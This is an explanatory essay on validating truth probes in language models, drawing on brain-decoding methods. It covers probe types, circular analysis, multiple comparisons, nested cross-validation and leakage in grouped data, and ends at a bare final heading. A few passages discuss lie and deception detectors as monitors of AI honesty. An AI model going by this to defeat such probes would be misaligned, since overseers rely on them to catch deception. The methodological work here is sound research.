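# What brain decoding methodology teaches about validating truth probes in language models

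## How brain decoders and truth probes work

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and predicts whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. Researchers want truth probes because language models output falsehoods, and in some of those cases the network may still encode the right answer. A probe that detected that answer would let people check the model's output against its internal activity.

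Since the early 2000s, neuroscientists have trained classifiers on brain recordings to predict what a person is looking at or holding in memory, a practice they call decoding or multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA). Several machine learning groups applied the idea to artificial networks around 2016. By then, neuroscientists had spent years arguing about what a successful decoder shows. Much of that argument also applies to artificial networks, because researchers in both fields are tempted to infer that a system must represent whatever a classifier can predict from its activity better than chance.

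### Decoding the tilt of a grating

In *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, for example, Haynes and Rees (2005) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to scan four people as they looked at a striped pattern, called a grating. The stripes tilted 45 degrees to the left in some 30-second blocks and 45 degrees to the right in others. fMRI measures the changes in blood oxygenation that follow neural activity and gives one number for each small cube of tissue, or voxel, here 3 mm on a side. From each image, Haynes and Rees kept the 100 voxels in primary visual cortex (V1) that responded most strongly to gratings of either tilt. Each image became a list of 100 numbers labeled left or right, and eight scanning runs produced 544 such lists per person.

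They trained the classifier on seven runs and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested on each run once. In training, they computed the average voxel pattern for each tilt and a covariance matrix that records how the voxels vary together. The classifier then assigned each test image to the tilt whose average was nearer to the image's pattern, using the covariance matrix to scale the distances. This method, linear discriminant analysis, is linear because the boundary between the two answers is a flat surface in the 100-dimensional space of voxel patterns.

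The classifier got about 60% of test images right using the single best voxel, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy levelled off at about 80% with 20 to 50 voxels. This was a surprise at the time because neurons that prefer the same orientation sit in patches about half a millimetre apart, while a 3 mm voxel pools roughly 40,000 neurons, a figure quoted in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016). The average over the V1 voxels showed no difference between the tilts, so the classifier must have been using the pattern across voxels.

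The method has hardly changed since. In 2026, *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* again trained a linear classifier on two-thirds of the data to distinguish orientations of 45 and 135 degrees, and tested it on the remaining third.

### The same recipe on a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama 2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. The experiment has the same design as the one with gratings, but sentences replace the gratings and the numbers in an activation replace the voxels. The researcher collects sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", half of them true, runs each through the model, and saves the activation at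 one chosen layer and token. The researcher then trains a classifier on most of these activations and tests it on the rest.

Researchers usually probe the last token, because most current models process text from left to right and only the final position can draw on the whole sentence. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used activations from the full stop at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B. Activations from the word before the full stop sometimes clustered by that word, so sentences ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

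Unlike the tilt of a grating, which is visible on the screen, the falsehood of the Denver sentence isn't contained in its letters, so a system has to know some geography to register it. This makes a working truth probe interesting, but it also means that a probe could work for a less interesting reason, such as true and false sentences differing in their wording.

### Two linear probes

The standard linear probe is logistic regression. It gives an activation x the probability

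p(x) = σ(θᵀx + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is a vector with as many entries as x, and θᵀx measures how far x lies along θ. The constant b is added to this, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The trained θ is a candidate truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark's alternative, the mass-mean probe, needs no fitting procedure. With μ⁺ the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, it sets

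θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p(x) = σ(θᵀx),

after shifting the data so that their overall mean is zero. For test data of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark add a correction, p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class mean. This corrected probe is linear discriminant analysis again, the very rule that sorted the gratings in 2005.

The correction matters because the direction that best classifies statements may differ from the direction along which truth moves the activations. Suppose an activation has two entries. Truth shifts the first entry by +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. An unrelated feature, such as topic, shifts both entries together by +2 or −2, equally often for true and false statements. The true statements then sit at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The class means are (1, 0)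 and (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which is the direction along which truth acts. But it misclassifies two of the four points, which is no better than chance. The direction (1, −1) classifies all four correctly, and logistic regression finds it. So does the corrected mass-mean probe, if the data has a little noise so that Σ has an inverse. A researcher should therefore use (1, −1) to classify statements, but probably (2, 0) to push the model from "false" to "true" and observe the effect.

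### Three early truth probes

The truth probes that later work keeps returning to date from 2022 and 2023. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), and recorded the activation for both. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the one group and the average "No" activation from the other, which removes the trivial difference in the last word. Then they trained a probe of the logistic form to make this quantity small, averaged over all pairs:

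[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared difference penalises a pair whose two probabilities do not add up to 1. The minimum penalises the trivial solution of giving 0.5 to everything. This method, contrast-consistent search, averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets. The model's own answers, after balancing between the two options, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

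Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to training on labeled data. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, applied to one layer of the language model at a time. They trained it on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and got average accuracies of 71% and 83% for the better layers of two models. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reproduced the pattern, with middle layers again doing best. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the same method to multiple-choice questions by scoring every answer and choosing the one with the highest score.

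Marks and Tegmark thought earlier datasets were too messy to show what a probe was detecting. They used fixed templates to build datasets of short, uncontroversial statements ("The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'") and negated versions. They then compared the mass-mean probe with logistic regression and contrast-consistent search. They also tested whether a probe trained on one dataset worked on the others, and whether pushing activations along the probe's direction changed the model's answers.

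### Accuracy, AUROC and chance

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a probe labels correctly. It depends on a threshold, normally 0.5, above which the probe's output counts as "true". The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones.

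A classifier can have low accuracy even when it ranks true sentences above false ones fairly well. Azaria and Mitchell tested theirs on 245 sentences that the language model had written itself, 119 true and 126 false. Using layer 28, it reached an accuracy of only 63.6% but an AUROC of 0.76, meaning that it scored the true sentence higher in about 76% of true-false pairs. Accuracy was low because the scores were too high overall, so the classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71.3%.

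Chance is the accuracy expected from guessing without any information about the label. It is 50% for two equally common classes, but researchers need to check it for each dataset. In the set of 245 sentences, for example, always answering "false" scores 51.4%. Contrast-consistent search uses no labels, so it can't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". For simplicity, Burns and colleagues scored both readings on each test set and kept the better one. Random guesses scored this way would average about 52% on a test set of 400 statements. The extra two points are small relative to an accuracy of 71.2%, but they matter for a probe that scores 53%.

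Researchers then use a statistical test to check whether a score is further above chance than luck would explain. Brain researchers often treat each person as one data point. For example, *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* subtracted 50% from each participant's accuracy and ran a signed-rank test on the differences.

### From a score to a claim about representation

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) coined the term "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if information can be decoded from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence of what those patterns represent. They think the dictum is false, though they found it throughout the imaging literature. Applied to language models, it would imply that a good truth-probe score is evidence that the model represents truth.

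Between the score and that conclusion lie several claims of quite different strength, and papers on probing slide between them easily:

1. Information about the label is present in the activations.
2. That information concerns truth, and not something that happens to go along with truth in the dataset.
3. Later computation in the model uses it.
4. The model represents truth.

If a decoder or probe scores above chance in an unbiased test, that score alone is evidence only that the brain activity or model activations contain information about the label.

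Whether the information concerns truth depends on what else differs between the true and false sentences. Marks and Tegmark say that researchers cannot use simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from "commonly believed". Contrast-consistent search raises the same concern even though it uses no labels, because any feature that reliably flips between the two members of a pair satisfies its objective. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent such feature need not be knowledge.

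Haynes and Rees's second experiment showed that a person's brain can hold information the person cannot report. They flashed each grating for 17 milliseconds at a time between longer flashes of a masking pattern, so that nobody could see its tilt. Participants who were asked to guess the tilt were right 50.3% of the time, while a classifier reading 100 voxels of their V1 was right about 57% of the time. Some part of the brain may still have used the information, because tilted patterns too fine to see are known to produce aftereffects, which means that some part of the visual system responds to them. A claim that the brain does or doesn't use information therefore needs to specify the use. As de-Wit and colleagues point out, a decoder shows that an experimenter can read a signal, but the question about the brain is whether the rest of the cortex can and does read it.

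Ritchie and colleagues treat a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Even this fairly minimal notion requires more than decodability.

### Fitting the probe to the question

*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) is the most direct attempt to bring the debate about brain decoding to machine learning. It defines a probe as a model that learns the best mapping between a system's activations X and a set of features Y that the researcher defines independently of the system.

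Decoders and encoders work in opposite directions. A decoder tests whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, ignoring everything else that makes them vary. An encoder predicts the activations from the feature and measures how much of their variation the feature explains. Nearly all truth probes are decoders. A truth label might be perfectly decodable from a layer's activations while explaining only a small part of their variation.

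The other choice is expressivity, meaning how complicated a mapping the probe may learn. Neuroscientists call the problem with unlimited expressivity "decoding from the retina". Everything a person sees passes through the retina, so a powerful enough classifier could find faces in retinal signals. Nobody would conclude that the retina recognises faces, because the classifier would be doing the recognising. Truth probes vary widely in expressivity. A linear probe on a 4,096-entry activation has 4,097 parameters, while Azaria and Mitchell's network has about 1.09 million, which they trained on roughly 5,000 sentences.

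Ivanova and colleagues argue that the right setting depends on the research goal. They list five goals, and the last column here restates each as a question about truth.

| Goal | Suitable probe | Question about truth |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a feature is predictable | Decoder with no limit on expressivity | Can anything recover the label from this layer? |
| Compare sets of features | Encoder | Does truth explain more of the activations than word probability does? |
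| Guide an intervention | Decoder or encoder, no set limit | Which component should an experimenter remove or shift? |
| Find out whether later stages could use the feature | Decoder no stronger than the next stage | Could the next layer pick truth up directly? |
| Discover structure | Either, with the simplicity of the mapping as the finding | Does truth lie along one straight direction? |

Under this scheme, Azaria and Mitchell's network provides evidence about predictability, and the linear probes provide evidence about structure as well. Whether information can be decoded linearly is a weaker guide to whether a system uses it than people tend to assume. Many neuroscientists use only linear decoders because, they reason, a downstream area could perform the same computation, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that most layer-to-layer steps in language models are nonlinear. The next layer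 could therefore extract information that a linear probe misses.

### Where models differ from brains

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the study of brains and of artificial networks as one joint problem, with decoding among the shared tools. They also note that the builder of a network specifies its training objective, while neuroscientists have to infer what a brain region is for. Knowing the objective lets researchers ask why training would lead a model to separate true from false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text where true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later it learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its error in predicting the next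 tokens.

Brain recordings are also coarser and fewer than recordings from language models. An fMRI decoder works from blood oxygenation in coarse voxels, so when it fails, the brain may still hold the information in a form the scanner cannot detect. Chris Olah stresses in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that researchers can record every neuron's response in an artificial network to as many inputs as they like. Haynes and Rees's 544 images per person came from only 32 blocks of viewing, and Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, had 20 to 24 trials for each orientation. Marks and Tegmark's largest dataset has 31,960 statements, and adding more takes little work beyond labelling them.

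With data this abundant, a failure to decode something tells us more than it did in V1, and a success tells us somewhat less. Decoding tilt with 80% accuracy was notable in V1 because the data were so blurry. A complete recording of a language model that has just processed a sentence will contain a great deal of information about that sentence, including its topic, length and vocabulary. With thousands of examples, a classifier can also exploit quite faint regularities, so above-chance decoding is easy to achieve.

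The clearest advantage of studying language models is that researchers can intervene on them more precisely. Neuroscientists combine decoding with stimulation and with studies of brain damage, but Ivanova and colleagues observe that these manipulations are typically less precise than those possible in artificial systems. Marks and Tegmark, for example, could replace the activation above a single token at a single layer with the one from a sentence about Toronto instead of Chicago. They kept every other input to the computation the same and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

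## Choosing a probe with the same data that test it

Even the weakest claim about a probe, that the activations contain some information about the label, depends on an unbiased test. A test can be biased even when the probe is trained on one set of statements and tested on another. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at every layer, scores all of them on the same test statements, and reports the best score. The researcher has used the test statements both to pick the probe and to grade it. Neuroscientists call this double dipping, or circular analysis, and they argued about it heatedly in 2009 after two groups showed how common it was in brain imaging.

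### Decoding from random numbers

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) started with real fMRI recordings of the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. People had looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to decode both the object's category and the person's task from the voxel patterns.

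1. Using all the scanning runs together, they kept every voxel that responded differently to any two conditions at p < 0.001, a level that pure noise reaches in one test out of a thousand.
2. They split the runs, with the odd ones for training and the even ones for testing.
3. For each pair of conditions, they gave each test pattern the label of the training pattern that it resembled more.

The training and test runs appear properly separated, and accuracy was above 90% for both category and task. But the same steps produced equivalent results when applied to the output of a random number generator.

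The error comes from choosing voxels using all the runs, including the test runs. A voxel of pure noise is selected only if its random values happen to vary with the conditions over the whole experiment, which usually means in both the odd and the even runs. The classifier learns these chance patterns from the odd runs, and its test accuracy is inflated because the same patterns appear in the even runs. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, where task and category decoding had both been above 90% accurate, task decoding also fell to chance, while category decoding fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The original task result was therefore an artefact, and the category result was real but exaggerated.

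Researchers rarely make the cruder version of this mistake, testing a classifier on its own training data. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can fit any labelling of 4,097 statements, barring coincidences such as two statements with identical activations, so perfect training accuracy on that many statements is no evidence that the probe detects truth. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that selecting voxels is a simpler form of training a classifier, because a classifier gives each voxel a weight and selection limits those weights to 0 or 1.

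### When the selected region is real

Selection can bias a later test on the same data even when the selected effect is real. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain volume with a block of 100 active voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They searched the volume for voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a strict correction for the number of tests, and found the block. They then averaged the selected voxels and compared A with B in the same data. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, where a correct test would give about five.

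The search was more likely to select voxels at the edges of the block if noise had raised their response to A, so the selected region as a whole seemed to prefer A.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked how common such analyses were by reading all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since a paper's argument may not depend on the distorted number and the distortion may be small.

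### Inflated correlations and a dead salmon

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, came to the problem from results that looked too good. Some studies reported correlations of .88 or even .96 between people's brain activity and their scores on a measure of distress or anxiety. Noise in either measurement pulls a correlation down:

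observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B),

where the reliability of a measure is how well it agrees with itself on repetition. Personality scales seldom do better than .8 and fMRI seldom better than .7. Even a perfect underlying relationship should therefore appear as a correlation of at most about .74.

Vul and colleagues surveyed researchers about 55 articles and got answers about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated the personality measure with each voxel separately, kept the voxels with high correlations, and then reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. To show that this method can produce a strong correlation between unrelated things, Vul and colleagues correlated the temperature on Adak Island in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept only the stocks with the strongest correlations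 and got an average of −0.87.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon with fMRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. Comparing photographs with rest at p < 0.001, they found 16 significant voxels out of 8,064, including a cluster in the brain cavity. At that threshold, 8,064 tests produce about eight false positives on average, even when there is no brain activity. After they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were significant.

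The salmon illustrates uncorrected multiple comparisons, which is a different error from circular selection, as Bennett and colleagues explain in a later journal version. A researcher who runs thousands of tests, each at a threshold meant for one, will find effects that do not exist. In circular selection, the researcher picks voxels for their high correlation and then reports that correlation, which overstates its size whether or not there is a real effect. Correcting for the number of tests removes most false discoveries but does not reduce this inflation, and can even increase it. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, blamed the high correlations mainly on small samples combined with strict thresholds. With a dozen participants, a correlation must be very large to pass a strict threshold.

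### What the dispute settled

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the criticised studies in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. They argued that a whole-brain search is a valid one-step test for regions where the correlation reliably differs from zero, and that the correlation values and scatterplots reported afterwards only described what the search had found. They accepted that these values run too high, but estimated the bias at only .12, based on Vul and colleagues' survey.

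A properly corrected search can show that a correlation isn't zero, as Vul and colleagues granted in their *Reply to comments* (2009). They were less willing to accept the .12. The bias depends on each study's sample size, threshold and noise, so no single figure can correct for it. In the one reanalysis they knew of, a correlation of about .81 dropped to about .56 with independent data, which cuts the share of variance explained from 66% to 31%. They also showed that researchers had relied on the size of the correlations. In a 2005 fMRI study, for example, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute compared the 74% of variance "explained" by brain activity with 16% for a questionnaire, and drew conclusions about the future of personality research.

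In 2010, Kriegeskorte and Vul wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* with three other methodologists, including Thomas Nichols, who had defended the field's methods the year before. All five agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size and that nobody should base statistical inference on them. They disagreed about whether papers should report them at all. Kriegeskorte and Vul said no, while Nichols would allow it if a valid test had detected the effect and the paper labelled the estimate as circular.

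These five now agreed on the principle, but nobody could know how much circular analysis had damaged the published literature without reanalysing the data. The practice also persisted, and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) still listed it.

### Two hundred useless probes

Researchers can make the same error in many ways with truth probes. They have to choose a layer, a token position, a type of probe and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe from fitting noise. If they train the probe without labels, they must also decide which end of its direction means "true". They can make any of these choices based on the test score. They can also choose statements this way, for instance by dropping a dataset as too noisy after seeing the probe fail on it.

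Take a model with 40 layers and a researcher who tries five token positions at each, which makes 200 probes. Suppose that none of them has picked up anything about truth, so each labels a test statement correctly with probability one half. On n test statements, the accuracy of such a probe varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The highest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean on average, so

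expected best accuracy ≈ 0.5 + 2.75 × 0.5/√n.

| Test statements | Standard deviation for one probe | Best of 200, independent | Best of 200, correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 63.7% | 54.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 54.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51.4% | 50.4% |

With 100 statements, the best of 200 useless probes can score 64%, which looks respectable. A single useless probe, chosen in advance, would score that high only about once in 300 attempts, so a researcher who forgot about the other 199 would report p ≈ 0.003. But the chance that at least one of 200 independent useless probes reaches 64% is nearly one in two. The researcher has made both errors, because the p-value ignores the number of comparisons and the 64% is a circular estimate.

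If the probes do carry information, choosing the best one with the test data overstates its accuracy, but the conclusion that the information exists is still correct. Lieberman and colleagues made a similar point about the brain. If 200 independent probes each had a true accuracy of 70%, the best would score about 82% on 100 statements.

Real layers are far from independent, which makes the problem smaller. Each layer of a typical language model adds its output to a running total that the next layer receives. Activations at neighbouring layers therefore overlap heavily, and probes trained on them tend to make the same mistakes. If all 200 probes gave identical answers, the researcher would effectively have tried only one. The last column of the table assumes that the scores of any two probes correlate at 0.9. This multiplies the best probe's excess over 50% by √(1 − 0.9), or about a third,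 the same reduction as from a test set ten times larger. The true correlation is seldom known, but a maximum-statistic permutation test takes it into account. The test shuffles the labels many times and records the best score of all the probes each time.

For many truth probes, then, choosing a layer by test score inflates that score only slightly. Picking the best of 200 candidates cannot explain a score of 90% on 10,000 statements. The inflation can be much larger on small test sets. Azaria and Mitchell used 245 model-written sentences, and on a test set of that size, the best of 200 independent probes that guess at random would score about 59% on average.

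### Selecting by transfer

Using more statements doesn't solve the problem when a researcher selects a probe by transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. Suppose the researcher trains probes on plain statements about cities and picks the layer where the probe does best on negated ones. With a million negated statements, chance barely affects the score. But the researcher can no longer claim that a probe built from plain statements alone also handles negation, because they used the negated statements to choose the layer. The score is also an unreliable predictor of how the probe will do on a third kind of statement, since the layer that works best for negation may not work well for, say, statements joined by "or".

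The relevant count here is the number of kinds of statement, and a study may have only a handful. The joint paper of 2010 similarly argued that more scans of the same participants are enough for conclusions about those participants, but that conclusions about people in general require new people.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) shows how much a probe's score can depend on its layer. For one lie-detection probe on Llama 3.3 70B, the usual validation procedure picked layer 5. The researchers considered this unusually early and chose again using role-play data, which gave layer 36. The later layer raised the score from 0.505 to 0.956 on one evaluation but lowered it from 0.292 to 0.000 on another. The two evaluations therefore favor different layers, and selecting by the first would make the detector look nearly perfect. Changing the selection rule after seeing what it picked can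 also bias results, but the paper reports the results for both layers, so readers can see what difference the change made.

### Avoiding the problem

Under the policy that Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed, researchers first ask whether they need to select anything. A brain researcher can avoid selection by mapping the whole volume, reporting every location and correcting for the number of tests. The equivalent for a truth probe is to report every layer. *DePass* (2025) does this, fitting one logistic regression per layer and reporting held-out accuracy for each. Accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle-to-late layers. The full curve also shows whether the best layer is part of a broad plateau or a lone spike, which is more likely to be luck.

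If a study needs a single layer, the researcher can choose it by a criterion independent of the result. Brain researchers can use anatomy, such as the boundaries of the amygdala, and researchers probing a model can use depth. The deception probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) read six layers at fixed fractions of the model's depth, from 0.3 to 0.9, regardless of the scores. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) used the final layer to compare the effects of relevant and random context, reasoning that it is closest to the text the model generates.

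Some selection criteria look independent of the test but still bias it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the example of choosing voxels by their total response to A and B, then testing the difference between A and B. If there are fewer trials of B, the average for B is noisier. Voxels whose average for B is high by chance are then more likely to be selected, which biases the comparison towards B.

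In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose which layer to probe by the ratio of the variance between true and false statements to the variance within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layer 12, counting from zero. Computing this ratio doesn't require a probe, but it does use the truth labels, and a linear probe will tend to do well wherever the ratio is high. Researchers therefore need to compute it on statements outside the test set, just as they would if they chose a layer by probe accuracy. Bao and colleagues computed it on plain statements, negations, conjunctions and disjunctions, the same kinds of statement across which they later studied generalisation. It's hard to say how much this helped the probes, and the effect may have been very small.

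When no independent criterion is available, the remaining option is independent data. The simplest version has three parts: training statements to fit the probes, validation statements to choose among them, and test statements to grade the winner. With few statements this is wasteful, and nested cross-validation makes better use of them. For 1,000 statements and the 200 candidate probes above, it works like this:

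1. Divide the statements into five groups of 200 and set one group aside.
2. Within the other 800, run an ordinary cross-validation for each of the 200 combinations of layer and position: train on 640 statements, test on 160, and rotate until every statement has served as a test case.
3. Pick the combination with the best average, retrain it on all 800, and score it once on the 200 set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other four groups set aside, and average the five scores.

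Nested cross-validation takes about 5,000 fits, which is manageable for linear probes. Each round repeats the selection without using the statements held out for testing. Running an ordinary cross-validation for all 200 combinations and reporting the best average would still be double dipping. The nested average describes the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than that of any single probe. The selected layer may well differ across the five rounds, and if it varies widely, the researcher has little basis for claiming that truth is most decodable at one depth.

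To check for leaks, the researcher can run the whole procedure on data without any information about truth, such as statements with shuffled labels. Without a leak, accuracy should be close to 50%.

The safest evidence for the probe a paper finally recommends comes from a frozen test set, which the researcher sets aside before making any choices and uses only once. If the paper claims transfer, the test set should include whole kinds of statement that played no part in the selection. A researcher who dislikes the final score and goes back to change the layer needs a new test set, because the old one has now influenced the choice of probe.

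Shared datasets make it harder to keep a test set separate from the choice of probe. Bao and colleagues, for example, took their statements from an earlier truth-probe paper. A researcher who picks a layer because it did well in someone else's results on the same statements has already used those statements to make the choice, even without running a probe on them.

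## What a held-out test set does and does not show

When a researcher keeps some statements out of both fitting and selecting the probe, its accuracy on those statements is an unbiased estimate of how often it would be right on new statements produced in the same way as the training statements. If the training statements all have the form "The city of X is in Y", this accuracy doesn't show how well the probe would do on statements about chemistry or sentences with "not" in them.

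The estimate also assumes that the test cases are independent of the training cases. In practice, cases often come in groups that share something besides the label, such as a recording session, a city or a sentence template. Statisticians call such a shared property a nuisance variable if it is of no interest in itself. If a nuisance variable correlates with the label, a classifier can learn it from the training cases and use it to predict the labels of the test cases. This problem is easy to miss because it can occur even when no test case appears in the training set.

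### Forty categories in forty blocks

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. For *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2016), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues recorded EEG from seven people looking at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 categories such as pandas and pianos. They trained a neural network to identify the category from just under half a second of EEG. It was right about 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier system had reached 29% with only 12 categories. A 2017 version of the study, with six people and 128 electrodes instead of 32, reached 82.9%.

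In the 2016 study, the researchers put all participants' responses to a given photograph in the same part of the data, so no test photograph appeared in training. They made their design choices on separate validation photographs and described the test set as "uncontaminated".

Each participant saw the 50 photographs of one category in a row, then a black screen for ten seconds, then the next category. Scalp voltages drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures. Every test trial came from the same 25 seconds as dozens of training trials with the same label, so a classifier could predict the category from the drift.

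Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, traced the 2017 result to this design. They reanalysed the original recordings and made new ones of a single person, who saw the same photographs once in category blocks and once in shuffled order. These are the accuracies of one of their classifiers, a linear support vector machine:

| Recording | Label to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
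| Original, original split | Category | 94.0% |
| Original, tested on a person left out of training | Category | 3.4% |
| New, one category per block | Category | 100% |
| New, shuffled order | Category | 2.7% |
| New, shuffled order | An arbitrary label for each block | 100% |

The last row is the most damaging, because a block of mixed pandas, pianos and pizzas has no category, yet the classifier identified each trial's block perfectly. The failure on a new person would have been weaker evidence by itself. EEG differs between people, so a classifier that had learned something real about pandas might still fail on someone new. Li and colleagues also found that a single millisecond of the original data, taken at a random moment in each trial, was enough for 90.3% accuracy. This would be strange if the classifier relied on how the brain's response to a picture unfolds over time.

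Filtering out frequencies below 14 Hz cut the original network's accuracy from about 93% to 32.4%. That is still far above the 2.5% expected by chance, but it is not enough to support the claim, because one network still reached 47.7% when Li and colleagues similarly filtered their shuffled recording and used the arbitrary block labels.

A reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), disputed the size of the problem. It argued that the correlations last seconds rather than minutes, and that showing pictures in rapid shuffled order suppresses the signals a classifier needs. Its shuffled recording, with block labels, gave an inflation of less than 10%, compared with the roughly 50% it attributed to the critics. The inflation may well vary between laboratories, but a test set taken from the same blocks can't show how large it is,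 because category and time coincide perfectly there.

### Reconstruction from forty clusters

A test set can resemble the training set too closely even without drift. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods for turning fMRI recordings into pictures of what a person is seeing. Both predict features of the image and of its text description from brain activity, then pass them to an AI image generator. Their results had looked impressive on the Natural Scene Dataset, which has around 30,000 brain samples per person. But Shirakawa and colleagues found that, based on their text descriptions, the images fell into only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and that the training and test images came from the same clusters.

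They then removed one cluster at a time from training and checked whether the predicted features of its test images fell nearest to the right cluster. Accuracy dropped for every cluster and was frequently 0%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. On another dataset, designed to keep training and test categories separate, the two methods still produced realistic pictures, but often of the wrong thing, even when the person was looking at a simple geometric shape. An older method gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets, so the recordings were not the cause of the failures.

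Pairwise identification, a more lenient measure, hid the failure. It counts a success whenever the prediction is closer to the right test image than to another one picked at random, so a poor match can still count. The score therefore often stayed above its 50% chance level even when the whole cluster was missing from training.

The collapse follows from the algebra of linear regression. Let the rows of X be the training brain patterns and yᵢ the features of the i-th training image. For a new brain pattern x, ridge regression with penalty λ predicts

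ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ, where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x.

The decoder's prediction is a weighted sum of the training features, whatever the brain pattern. If those features fall into 40 tight clusters, every prediction is close to a mixture of the 40 cluster averages. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues found that training on more clusters made it possible to predict features outside those clusters. A mass-mean truth direction is also a weighted sum of its training examples. If all of those examples are about cities, the direction can only capture how activations vary among statements about cities.

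A second problem with one of the reconstruction methods was double dipping. Its developers generated five pictures for each test image and showed the one most similar to the target. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data, repeated this selection, and still got convincing pictures.

### The same leak in lists of statements

Truth datasets have an equivalent of the EEG block. Suppose most statements that mention India are true. A random split preserves this imbalance in both the training and test sets, so a probe that only detects mentions of India will beat chance on the test set.

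Facts, like names, can leak from the training set into the test set. A dataset might contain "The city of Paris is in France" and also a longer sentence joining that claim to one about Dortmund. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has memorised something about Paris and France will appear to recognise truth. Templates cause less trouble within a dataset because true and false statements usually share them, but they also mean that every test sentence has a form the probe was trained on.

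The usual remedy is a grouped split, which puts each city in either the training set or the test set, but not both. Countries need to be split the same way, since dozens of cities may be in the same country.

### Scores below 50% with nothing learned

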